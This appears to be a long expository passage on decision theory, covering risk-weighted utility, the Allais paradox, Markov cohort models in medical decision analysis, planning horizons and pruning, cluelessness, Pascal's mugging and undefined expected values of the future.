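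Risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to the next better outcome, it adds the increase in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which gives a 1/2 chance of an improvement a weight of 1/4.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show what grouping does to this theory. Take a gamble with utilities 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3. Its risk-weighted value is

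0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

Now merge the two lower outcomes. Between them they form an even gamble on 0 or 1, with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The new gamble gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its value is

1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9.

Expected utility is 1 before and after the merger.

Giving the merged outcome a utility of 3/8 would restore the value of 5/9 in this case. But if the third outcome had utility −1 instead of 2, the merged outcome would need a utility of 1/4. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value in her theory, because its contribution depends on what surrounds it. An agent must therefore apply the theory to final outcomes in the grand world. Buchak sees this as a merit, since it makes the agent attend to what ultimately matters. Rachael Briggs objected that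 such agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak denies that this makes them irrational, but the loss is serious for an agent with little time to calculate.

### The safe million

The main advertisement for risk-weighted theory is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| Option | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
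| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B and C to D, which violates expected utility theory. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring A means that 0.11 times the utility of a million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million, and preferring C means the opposite. Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when Allais tested him, then revised them. The usual answers are consistent with risk-weighted theory. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p², A beats B by 1 to 0.9901, and C beats D by 0.02 to 0.0121.

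These sums treat a million dollars as a final outcome, but a millionaire can still fall ill, divorce or lose the money. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. The theory then ranks B above A, with values of 0.900 and 0.887. It still ranks C above D, so its rankings now match those of expected utility theory.

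When r(p) = p², the value of a gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. If both draws come from the same bell curve, the worse one is on average 0.113 below the centre. This is always the case with A, so its value falls from 1 to 0.887. With B, the draws come from different curves about a fifth of the time. The worse draw is then almost always from the lower curve, and the spread within the curves causes no further loss on average, so the uncertainty of life lowers B's value less than A's.

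Thoma and Weisberg also tried a standard deviation of 0.2 and found no power of p between 1 and 10 that gives the usual answers. With 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but the agent would then have to give less than a one in 10^22 chance that life with the million will be no better than the life she expected without it. In another version, they let money make life more secure, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes. B still scored higher, by 0.945 to 0.944. Some other combinations did work, but only if the rich had very secure lives and the agent was strongly averse to risk.

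Buchak replied that the curves should be lopsided, because a million dollars probably leads to a very good life, with a small chance of a much worse one, while life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance of being wonderful. She also lowered the utility of five million from 2 to 1.3. With these changes, r(p) = p² gives the usual answers again. The 0.17 she gives as the curves' spread is a scale parameter. Their standard deviation is about 0.106, close to the 0.1 that she agrees is too small for ordinary bell curves. Under her figures, the chance that life with the million is no better than the average life without it is about one in three million. This is roughly the same chance that Thoma and Weisberg found in their main calculation and considered implausibly low.

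Her other reply is that Allais's choices are a thought experiment, and people set the rest of life aside when they answer it. She cites studies that found the same pattern with health outcomes, which are less obviously a means to something else. Her theory describes people's reasoning if they face the simple choice, but she says they are misapplying that reasoning if they face the complicated one. This reply defends the theory as an account of an intuition, but the theory loses most of its use as advice, because no real prize removes every other uncertainty from a life.

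Economists have found a similar problem in many other theories of risk aversion. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) calculates how much unrelated risk would make an agent accept small gambles under cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people actually choose. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) reports that these economists concluded that a theory can explain common choices only if it assumes that people evaluate independent risks separately. So people do seem to think in small worlds, but that doesn't make it rational.

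Thoma and Weisberg consider whether a risk-weighted agent could decide how much detail is relevant and leave the rest unexamined. Her best choice under the theory would then depend on how she describes the outcomes, and a detail she leaves out of one choice, such as the interest on the million, may well matter to her in another. They argue that an agent who only has time to consider a small world should use ordinary expected utility in it, even if she accepts Buchak's theory. Buchak grants that, under plausible assumptions, the two theories lead to almost the same choices in the grand world, and only expected utility gives the same answer after outcomes are grouped.

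## Working year by year with summary states

Grouping lives is exact only if we use the right average for each group. With the two treatments, we could calculate these averages in a few lines because the model reduces the patient's situation to a summary state (well, disabled or dead). A summary state is a short description of the present that contains everything the model uses to predict what comes next. With an assumption about utility, summary states let us replace the sum over lives with a much shorter calculation.

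### Two assumptions and a recursion

The Markov assumption is that the chances of next year's states depend only on this year's state. All disabled patients then have the same prognosis, whether they were well for one year or ten before that. If a patient starts in state s₀ and ends the following years in s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of that life is the product of its yearly chances:

P(L) = P(s₁ | s₀) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

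The other assumption is that the utility of a life is the sum of the utilities of its years:

U(L) = u(s₁) + u(s₂) + u(s₃) + …

Let V(s) be the expected utility of everything still to come for a patient who begins a year in state s. Group the possible lives by the state s′ in which that year ends. Every life in a group gets u(s′) for the year, plus the utility of its later years. Because of the Markov assumption, those later years have the same chances as for anyone else who begins a year in s′, so on average they are worth V(s′). Weighting the groups by their probabilities gives

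V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × (u(s′) + V(s′)), over the states s′.

So the value of a state is the utility expected this year plus the probability-weighted average value of the states in which next year may begin. This formula is recursive because V, the value of a state, appears on both sides.

For a disabled patient, this year is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, so V(disabled) = 0.42 + 0.6 × V(disabled), which gives 0.42 / 0.4 = 1.05. For a well patient who stays, this year is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74, and

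V(well) = 0.74 + 0.6 × V(well) + 0.2 × 1.05,

which gives 0.95 / 0.4 = 2.375, the exact value.

The recursion saves much more work if patients can recover and relapse, because there are then more than two billion possible lives over 30 years. Three states allow at most nine transitions each year, so the recursion would need at most 270 multiplications.

### Following 10,000 patients

The same calculation can run forwards by following an imaginary group of patients and adding up their utility each year. Medical analysts call this a cohort simulation. For 10,000 patients who stay, the first three years go as follows.

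| End of year | Well | Disabled | Dead | Quality-adjusted years | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 5,280 | 12,680 |
| 3 | 2,160 | 2,160 | 5,680 | 3,672 | 16,352 |

The 2,400 disabled patients at the end of the second year are 20 percent of the 6,000 who began it well and 60 percent of the 2,000 who began it disabled. After three years, the running total is 1.635 quality-adjusted years per patient, or 69 percent of the exact 2.375. We could continue until nearly everyone has died, as Sonnenberg and Beck did by carrying their calculation through 24 years, but the recursion already gives the value of the remaining years. The 2,160 well patients can expect 2.375 quality-adjusted years each and the 2,160 disabled patients 1.05 each, for a total of 7,398. Adding this to the 16,352 accumulated so far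 gives 23,750, which is exactly 2.375 per patient.

Matrix algebra gives the total for all years in one step. Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues (2021), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R*, write the shares of the group in each state as a row of numbers and the yearly chances as a square table, or matrix. Multiplying the row by the matrix gives next year's row. Let Q be the part of the matrix that covers only the living states. For staying, its rows are (0.6, 0.2) for well and (0, 0.6) for disabled. The expected time in each state is then

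1 + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (1 − Q)⁻¹,

where 1 is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6). The first row of the result is (2.5, 1.25), so a patient who starts well spends 2.5 years well and 1.25 disabled. The sum includes the starting moment as a well year, so under our end-of-year rule we subtract 1 and again get 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.25 = 2.375.

The matrix solution works only if the chances stay the same every year, but patients become more likely to die as they age. A cohort simulation can use a different matrix each year. Sonnenberg and Beck wrote in 1993 that medicine had largely abandoned the matrix solution because software could by then do the simulation's repetitive sums.

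### Choosing again every year

So far the patient makes one choice and then waits. In the 1950s, the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed a version of the recursion for agents who can choose at every step. The value of a state is then what the best available action gives:

V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (u(s′) + V(s′)).

The best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so the agent can work it out once and store its value. If the chances change with age, the agent starts with the last year and works backwards.

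Suppose a well patient can have the operation in any year. We found earlier that having it now (2.459) is better than waiting a year and then having it (2.425). This also rules out waiting until the third year or the tenth, because those plans also start with a year of waiting and then do no better than operating at the end of it. The linear program we solved earlier was another way to write Bellman's equation, with one inequality for each action.

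A patient who can recover and relapse, and who has two options each year, can choose from 2^1023 complete plans over ten years. With summary states, the patient only needs to compare the two options once in the first year and twice in each of the next nine, once for each living state, for a total of 19 comparisons.

### When in the year patients die

Sonnenberg and Beck's half-year correction to the end-of-year rule assumes that patients change state halfway through the year on average. Each end-of-year count then falls in the middle of the 12 months it covers, which leaves out the first six months. To cover those months, the correction adds half a year for everyone alive at the start. It also subtracts half a year for each patient still alive when the counting stops.

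The correction adds 0.5 to staying but only 0.45 to the operation, since one patient in ten dies in surgery. This shrinks the operation's lead by 0.05, from 0.084 to 0.034. If the risks are constant within each year, calculus gives exact totals of 2.852 for staying and 2.891 for the operation, a lead of 0.039. The corrected totals are about 0.02 too high, but the corrected lead is only 0.005 too low.

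An analyst can also use shorter steps, such as months, but dividing the yearly chances by twelve gives the wrong monthly chances. Suppose a disabled patient has a 0.4 chance of dying within a year. With a monthly chance of 0.4 / 12, only a third of such patients would die in a year, because fewer are left to die each month. Alarid-Escudero and colleagues instead convert the yearly chance p into a rate, −ln(1 − p), divide the rate by twelve, and convert the result back into a chance. This gives 0.0417 a month instead of 0.0333.

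*Factors influencing the cost-effectiveness of novel oral anticoagulants* reviews 103 studies of drugs that prevent clots in people with an irregular heartbeat, and only 10 reported using the half-year correction. Leaving it out matters less when the steps are short, and 80 of the 103 studies used steps of three months or less. With three-month steps, the correction would change the operation's lead by only about 0.0125.

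### One divided by the death rate

A cohort simulation needs a computer, or at least patience. In 1982 Beck, Jerome Kassirer and Stephen Pauker published a formula that a doctor could use at the bedside, the declining exponential approximation of life expectancy. It merges all the living states into one and assumes that the death rate never changes. If the rate is m per year, the fraction still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the average survival is 1 / m. The doctor adds the patient's background death rate to that of the disease:

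life expectancy = 1 /.

The background rate is one divided by the ordinary life expectancy of someone of the patient's age and sex. The disease rate can come from a trial. *Therapeutic Options in Docetaxel-Refractory Metastatic Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer*, a comparison of cancer drugs, calculates the death rate as −ln(S) / t, where S is the fraction of patients alive after t years.

Hozo, Guyatt and Djulbegovic (2025), in *Converting Evidence‐Based Summary of Findings Evidence Tables*, apply the formula to a 60-year-old man who has had a blood clot in a vein with no obvious cause. He can stop taking anticoagulants after a short course or take them indefinitely. His total death rate is about 0.0562 per year if he stops, which gives a life expectancy of 17.8 years, and about 0.0532 if he continues, which gives 18.8 years. Preventing three deaths a year per thousand patients thus appears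 to add a year to his life.

Hozo and colleagues also report a gain of about four quality-adjusted years, from 12.63 to 16.6. They calculate this by adding non-fatal events to the death rate as fractions of a death. A clot in the lung, for example, counts as 0.3 of a death, which in effect takes away 30 percent of the rest of the patient's quality-adjusted life, even if he recovers within a month. They consider it unlikely that they overstated the benefit, because the evidence about the drugs is good, though they concede that the low death rate may have inflated the result. But the formula could still be wrong even if the evidence about the rates is good.

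We can test the formula on the two treatments by counting all years of life equally. Of the patients who stay, 80 percent survive the first year, which gives a death rate of 0.223 and a life expectancy of 4.48 years. After successful surgery, 82.5 percent survive the first year, which gives 5.20 years, or 4.68 after allowing for deaths in surgery. By the formula, then, the operation adds 0.2 of a year. With the half-year correction, the cohort calculation gives 3.25 years for both options, with a difference of less than two days. The formula is inaccurate because the death rate rises as more of the patients become disabled.

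For younger patients, the main source of error is the constant background death rate. Hozo and colleagues give a rate of 0.028 a year for a 41-year-old man, which is several times his real risk at that age and far below his risk at 90. If the rate stayed constant, he would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 121. The formula therefore counts many years he would never have lived as lost to the disease, and so understates how long he will live with it. Hozo and colleagues report that it underestimates life expectancy at age 40 by about 1.5 years if the disease kills 5 to 10 percent of patients a year, and by up to 4 years if it kills fewer. For diseases that kill more than 10 percent a year, they put the error below a year at any age, and they call the approximation excellent for everyone over 50.

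This seems too generous if the disease's own death rate changes over time. *Inaccuracies in Estimates of Life Expectancies of Patients with Bronchial Cancer* (Benbassat, Zajicek and colleagues, 1993) used records from an American tumour registry to compare a constant cancer death rate with rates that varied with time since diagnosis. The constant rate understated life expectancy by up to 50 percent for younger patients with less advanced cancer, and overstated it by up to 65 percent for patients over 75 and for those of any age with advanced cancer.

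Holland, Ellis and colleagues (1999), in *Life Expectancy Estimation with Breast Cancer*, found that the formula overstates the benefit of breast screening for younger women and understates it for older women. These errors offset each other when the researchers combined all ages, so a check against the overall average would have missed them, even though they matter to every woman deciding whether to be screened.

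The constant-rate formula's accuracy also depends on whether a disease adds a fixed amount to the death rate or multiplies it. Siebert and Conrads-Frank (2004), in *A Systematic Comparison of the Performance of Gompertz Function*, tested both cases against full life tables, using a disease that triples the death rate at age 45. For men, the formula understated life expectancy by 6 percent if the disease added a fixed amount, and by 49 percent if it tripled the rate at every age. Tripling a constant rate cuts life expectancy by two thirds, but real death rates double roughly every eight years of adult life, so tripling them is more like being 13 years older. A formula based on rates that rise with age did better when the disease multiplied the rate (4 percent too low) and worse when it added a fixed amount (25 percent).

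van den Hout (2004), in *The GAME Estimate of Reduced Life Expectancy*, proposed a replacement that lets both rates vary. Its error from modelling ordinary Dutch death rates was less than two months, but it requires the disease's death rate to stay level or fall smoothly over time. That would rule it out for the patient with the artificial valve, whose risk rises with disability.

### When history matters

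The full cohort calculation avoids these errors only if its states adequately distinguish patients with different risks. Sonnenberg and Beck acknowledge that patients don't strictly satisfy the Markov assumption. For example, two people may both be well, but one has gallstones and the other has had their gallbladder removed. A model that gives them different risks needs a separate "well" state for each.

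This can change the choice between the two treatments. Suppose newly disabled patients have a 0.4 chance of dying in the following year, as before, but those who survive that year have only a 0.1 chance of dying in each later year. A patient who becomes disabled then spends an average of seven years disabled instead of 2.5. Staying is worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 × 0.7 = 3.95 quality-adjusted years and the operation 0.9 × (1.857 + 2.45) = 3.88, so the patient should stay. An analyst who used a single disabled state, with a death rate taken from records of the first year after a stroke, would recommend the operation.

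The remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. Here, separating "newly disabled" from "disabled for over a year" is enough. Sonnenberg and Beck use a separate state for each of the first three months after a heart attack, when surgery is most dangerous, and patients can pass through these states only in order. A risk that keeps changing requires more states. *A Tutorial on Time-Dependent Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (2021) replaces one "Sick" state with "Sick - cycle 1", "Sick - cycle 2" and so on. Age is easier, because everyone in the group ages together and the analyst can change the matrix each year.

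Each repair makes the model larger. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient's past would split every living state into 1,024. A model with n states has n² transition chances, so the largest model in the review of anticoagulant studies, with 29 states, had 841. Many will be zero, but the analyst has to estimate the others from records, and each split leaves fewer past patients in each state. If the state included the patient's whole history, the Markov assumption would automatically be true, but we would again have to go through the lives one at a time.

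### When years do not simply add up

The assumption that utility adds up over years is about what the patient wants, so we can't confirm it from medical records. It implies that 60 years at a quality weight of 0.05 are worth 3 quality-adjusted years, which is more than either treatment offers and more than two years in perfect health. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, objects that it is surely not irrational to prefer a short, happy life to a very long, barely tolerable one.

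He also points out that the answer depends on where we set the zero for a stage's value. Eleven stages worth 1 each beat a single stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life is worth −11 and the short one 8. Subtracting a constant from the utilities of whole outcomes doesn't change their ranking, but subtracting it from every stage lowers the total more for longer lives.

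In medicine the zero is less arbitrary than this suggests. Sonnenberg and Beck have to give death a utility of 0, because a patient spends unlimited time dead and any other number would make the total infinite. A year therefore has a utility of 0 if it is no better or worse than being dead, and subtracting 2 would mean life at the first level is worse than death. The analyst still has to find that zero point for each patient, and a small mistake adds up over a long life.

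Averaging the years instead of adding them fixes the problem with the zero, but Schwarz shows that it has other strange results. A long life at −10 throughout would be better than a short one at −11. Someone with six stages at 10 would also do better to add one miserable stage at −5, for an average of 7.86, than three decent ones at 3, for an average of 7.67. He concludes that utility belongs to the whole sequence of stages and need not break down into a separate amount for each stage.

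This affects the choice between the two treatments. Suppose the patient's utility is the square root of their total quality-adjusted years, so that four times as many of these years are only twice as good. Adding up over whole lives gives an expected utility of 1.29 for staying and 1.26 for the operation. This patient should stay, because the operation's advantage comes from a few very long lives, which count for less under this utility.

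The simple recursion cannot find this answer, because the value of another year depends on how many the patient has already had. We can again fix this by adding the numbers of well and disabled years so far to the state. Over 30 years this takes 496 living states. Because disability is permanent, that is also the number of possible lives, so the larger state saves no computation. If patients could recover and relapse, though, 931 living states would replace more than two billion possible lives.

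## Leaving out distant and improbable lives

Summary states save work only if there are few enough of them. When there are too many, an agent can shorten the sum by leaving out parts of it, such as the years after some date, a branch that starts badly, or very unlikely lives. The resulting error depends on how much value the omitted parts could contain.

### Stopping at a horizon

A horizon is the point in the future beyond which a calculation leaves out everything. Schwarz mentions in *Bounded Rationality* that ignoring the distant future often helps when a problem is still too large after the other simplifications.

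We can put a limit on the error if later years count for less. Suppose no year has a utility above R or below −R, and each year counts g times as much as the year before, where g is less than 1. The first year then has weight 1, the second g, the third g², and so on. An agent who stops after H years leaves out at most

g^H × R + g^(H+1) × R + g^(H+2) × R + … = g^H × R / (1 − g).

This guarantee is weak if g is close to 1. With a discount of 3 percent a year (g = 0.97) and R = 1, a calculation that stops after 50 years could miss up to 7.3 quality-adjusted years. Without discounting, the formula gives no limit on the error.

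We have counted all years equally in the two treatments, so g is 1 there. Stopping early can reverse the choice:

| Years counted | Staying | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 1.268 | 1.213 |
| 3 | 1.635 | 1.590 |
| 4 | 1.886 | 1.858 |
| 5 | 2.054 | 2.047 |
| 6 | 2.166 | 2.178 |
| All | 2.375 | 2.459 |

The risk of dying in surgery is immediate, while the better yearly odds of survival afterward take time to make up for it. A patient who looks five years ahead or less will therefore wrongly decline surgery.

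In this model the risk of death can take the place of discounting. At most 80 percent of the living survive any given year if they stay, so we can use 0.8 for g, and also for R, since the first year is worth at most 0.8 on average. The years left out of the total for staying are then worth at most 4 × 0.8^H. The years left out of the operation's total could only add to it, so once the operation is ahead, only the years left out of staying could change the answer. The operation moves ahead in year six, but the bound on those years doesn't fall below its lead, confirming the answer, until year 18. A patient who discounted by 3 percent and knew only the computed totals and nothing else about death rates would need a horizon of 208 years.

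The usual correction is to add an estimate of what the rest of life is worth to someone in each state at the horizon. Chess programs do this when they stop looking ahead and score the position they have reached. If the estimates are exact, the total is exact too, which is how we completed the cohort of 10,000 patients after three years. If each estimate is wrong by at most e, the total is wrong by at most g^H × e.

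Even crude estimates of the value of life beyond the horizon help. Suppose the patient guesses that the rest of life is worth 2 quality-adjusted years if they are well at the horizon and 1 if they are disabled. The guess for disability is close to the true figure of 1.05 under either option, but the guess for being well is too low, since the true figures are 2.375 for staying and 2.732 after the operation. With a three-year horizon, staying still scores higher, at 2.283 to 2.269. With a four-year horizon, the operation scores higher, at 2.334 to 2.318. Without the estimates, the horizon would have to be two years longer for the operation to come out ahead.

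People may do something similar. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which a person thinks a few steps ahead and then relies on values learned from past experience. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* builds a model of this kind, which uses stored values for every part of the tree it does not expand. This works well in familiar situations, but the patient has never had the operation, so they have no such values to use.

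### Pruning whole branches

An agent that prunes ignores some branches entirely and follows others further, whereas a horizon cuts every branch at the same depth. Pruning an option does not change the agent's decision if the agent would not have chosen it anyway, and some algorithms prune only options guaranteed to be worse than one they have already evaluated. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) point out that such guarantees still take a lot of computation and require information that people rarely have. They suspected that people use a cruder rule and stop thinking about a path as soon as it leads to a large loss.

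To test this, they gave 46 volunteers a map of six boxes. Two moves led out of each box, and each won or lost a fixed amount of money. The volunteers first practised until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. They then had to plan sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. With eight moves there are 256 possible sequences.

The best move won 140 pence, and several moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the group. In the 140 group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so pruning cost no money. In the other groups, the best route often went through the large loss to reach the large gain, and pruning cost the most money in the 70 group.

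Pruning can't be observed directly, so Huys and colleagues compared mathematical models of the volunteers' choices. A model that evaluated every sequence of moves to the end predicted 77 percent of the choices. The best model predicted 91 percent. It gave each person one probability of stopping after a large loss and another of stopping after any other move, and it counted everything beyond the stopping point as zero. It also included a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past. On average, a constant chance of stopping has the same effect as discounting. Someone who stops with probability 0.2 at each step gives the next step 0.8 of its full weight and the one after 0.64.

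The estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 volunteers. It was about the same in all three groups, although pruning led to worse results in only two of them. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex, which people do not adjust to its consequences. Volunteers in the 70 group accepted the loss when it came at the start of a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

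Another explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like gains. If a loss of 100 is followed by a gain of 140, the total is +40. Someone who stops at the loss values this at −100, but so does someone who considers both amounts and feels the loss as 240. The researchers therefore fitted models in which each amount could have any weight. Volunteers seemed to weigh large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but the models still needed pruning to explain their choices.

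Later studies support the main finding. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found pruning again in 30 depressed and 31 healthy people. Their participants weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss. This is the opposite of the earlier result, so dislike of losses is unlikely to explain the pruning in both studies. The 2012 study had also found more pruning in healthy volunteers with slightly low mood, but the 2022 study found no difference between its two groups and no link with the severity of depression. It used only the loss of 140, so it did not test whether depressed people prune more when pruning forfeits a lot of reward. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* used the loss of 70 and found more pruning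 in people with the disorder.

People also use shortcuts other than pruning in this task. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel, 2015) discusses a follow-up experiment in which people broke long sequences into shorter ones and reused solutions they had found earlier.

In all these experiments, each move had only one possible result. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, studied pruning by probability instead. Their 107 participants steered a spaceship between planets for three steps, and at each step could move to the next planet or jump to a distant one. A jump reached its target with probability 0.9 in one condition and 0.5 in the other, and otherwise landed on one of the target's two neighbours. Considering every result requires 4³ = 64 branches, while treating every jump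 as certain to succeed requires only 2³ = 8. In simulations, planning with only those 8 branches gave optimal performance when jumps succeeded with probability 0.9, and 89 percent of optimal performance when they succeeded with probability 0.5. The participants' choices suggested that they ignored the less likely landings.

The shortcut worked because missing a jump could cause only a limited loss and there were only three steps. It would be useless for choosing between the two treatments. In any year, a well patient will most likely stay well, so a patient who treated this as certain would expect to live forever under either option.

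### Do remote consequences cancel?

Many choices also affect other people long after the agent has died. Small changes in when people meet can change which children they conceive, and those children go on to affect others. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that even tiny changes may transform the whole future population this way. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He argued that consequentialism can hardly tell us what to do if we have no idea what most of the consequences of any act will be.

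The actual good and bad remote effects of an act generally do not cancel out. Suppose an act has a million independent remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The expected total is zero, but the actual total will typically be hundreds of units away from zero, which could easily exceed the benefit the agent had in mind.

The expected effects of two options on the distant future can cancel out. Suppose an agent thinks that helping a stranger across the road doesn't change the probability of any remote outcome. Remote outcomes then add the same amount to the expected value of helping and of not helping, so only the foreseeable difference matters. Similarly, *Consequentialism and cluelessness* says that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and that pointing out our ignorance of the distant future doesn't change this.

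Lenman had considered this reply and rejected it for several reasons. One is that ignorance does not entitle us to assign equal probabilities. Another is that the foreseeable benefit is tiny compared with everything else that depends on the act, and so gives us at best a very weak reason. The second point has little force within expected utility theory, where a weak reason is enough if there is no reason against the act. The first is more serious, although the reply only requires each remote outcome to be as likely under one option as under the other, not all remote outcomes to be equally likely.

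The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts the reply for what she calls simple cases, such as helping the stranger. We have no reason to think that helping is more likely than not helping to lead to a hurricane or a great scientist. In complex cases, we have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions but don't know how to weigh them. If a patient's operation makes a nurse late for dinner, the unforeseeable results of the delay are a simple case. A health service deciding whether to offer the operation to everyone faces a complex one. Longer lives affect pensions, families and the money left for other patients, and there are arguments on both sides about whether each effect is good. Leaving these effects out amounts to guessing that their expected difference is zero.

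*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even if the distinction holds, it justifies ignoring remote effects only when the evidence about them is symmetrical, which is rarely true of large public decisions.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

An agent might also leave out lives because they are improbable. If every life has a utility between −B and B, then leaving out lives with a total probability of p changes an option's expected utility by at most p × B. A patient can hardly live more than 120 years, so ignoring lives with a total probability of one in a million changes expected utility by at most 0.00012 of a quality-adjusted year, or about an hour.

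Leaving out lives with a total probability of one or two percent can affect the comparison. Suppose the patient ignores all lives with nine or more well years. These have a total probability of only 1.0 percent with staying and 1.9 percent with the operation, but leaving them out lowers the totals to 2.260 for staying and 2.240 for the operation, which makes staying look better. An analyst who estimates the average from a sample can instead draw such rare lives more often and correct for the extra draws afterwards.

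If utility has no upper limit, leaving out lives with a tiny total probability p can still cause an error of any size. A single life with probability p and utility 10 / p contributes 10 to the average, however small p is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a puzzle in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is even a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, handing over the wallet has an expected benefit of 1,000 happy days. Pascal values those days more than the wallet, so he hands it over.

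Pascal could say that he finds larger promises less credible. He then keeps his wallet if his probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises grow. But it takes only a few words to describe a number such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten billion. If Pascal's probability for a hypothesis depends mainly on how complicated it is to describe, then the promises can grow much faster than his probabilities fall.

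The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for the probabilities to fall. Very few people can decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so Pascal should think it correspondingly unlikely that he is one of them. Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasoned this way would have to reject any theory that gave them such influence, even if the evidence for it would otherwise be overwhelming.

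Cancelling doesn't solve the problem either. Keeping the wallet might also lead to a vast number of happy days by some unlikely route, but the two chances would have to be exactly equal to cancel. Almost equal chances are enough when the stakes are ordinary, whereas here a difference of one part in a trillion could still outweigh everything else.

### A future with no average

Pascal's problem is that one outcome dominates the average. With some gambles there is no average at all. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the payoff is 2^n / n, and it is a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. The probability of n tosses is 1 / 2^n, so the expected payoff should be

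1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the sum approaches 0.693. If we take one gain and then two losses each time, the sum becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which approaches 0.347. We can get any total by choosing the order. Expected utility theory has no rule for the order in which to add up the outcomes, so the game has no expected utility, and the theory doesn't even imply that the game is as good as itself.

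*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the future of humanity may be a gamble of this kind. The argument concerns moral views on which the best option has the highest expected utility. Utility here is the total value of everyone's lives, with no limit and no discounting for when a life occurs.

In Wilkinson's model, humanity eventually lives in many isolated clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. Each cluster may die out or found another, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. As the universe expands, the clusters move so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. The total value is roughly proportional to the combined number of years the clusters last. It may be positive or negative, because we do not know whether an average life will be good or bad.

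If founding and dying out are equally likely, the average value is undefined, even though every possible future has a finite value. A total a hundred times as large is only about ten times less likely, so larger totals contribute more and more to the average, without limit. The good futures add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, which have no defined sum.

Wilkinson considers the objections that growth might not continue forever, that a physical event might destroy every cluster at once, and that good lives might be more likely than bad ones. Wilkinson replies to the first two that we don't know that either is true. If the model has any probability above zero, the overall average is still undefined, even when the model is mixed with others whose averages are defined. Wilkinson answers the third objection by letting the model favour good or bad lives, which changes the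 balance between the two infinities but doesn't remove either of them.

The consequences would be absurd. An agent choosing between two breakfast cereals could not say that the options are equally good, even if both led to identical prospects. The agent also could not say that saving a child's life is better than not saving it, even if saving it added the same benefit to every possible future.

The argument depends on giving some probability to totals of any size. Someone certain that the total could not exceed some limit would have a defined average. But in the model with equal chances, raising that limit a hundredfold makes the good futures contribute about ten times as much, so the answer would depend heavily on a limit for which there is almost no evidence.

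### Three remedies

One remedy is to give utility an upper and a lower limit. Every gamble then has a defined expected utility, and Pascal can refuse the mugger if the mugger's best possible offer is too improbable to matter. Wilkinson points out that the future's average can be defined without strict limits if each further increase in value adds sufficiently less utility. In the model with equal chances, using the cube root of the total as utility would work, but using the square root would not.

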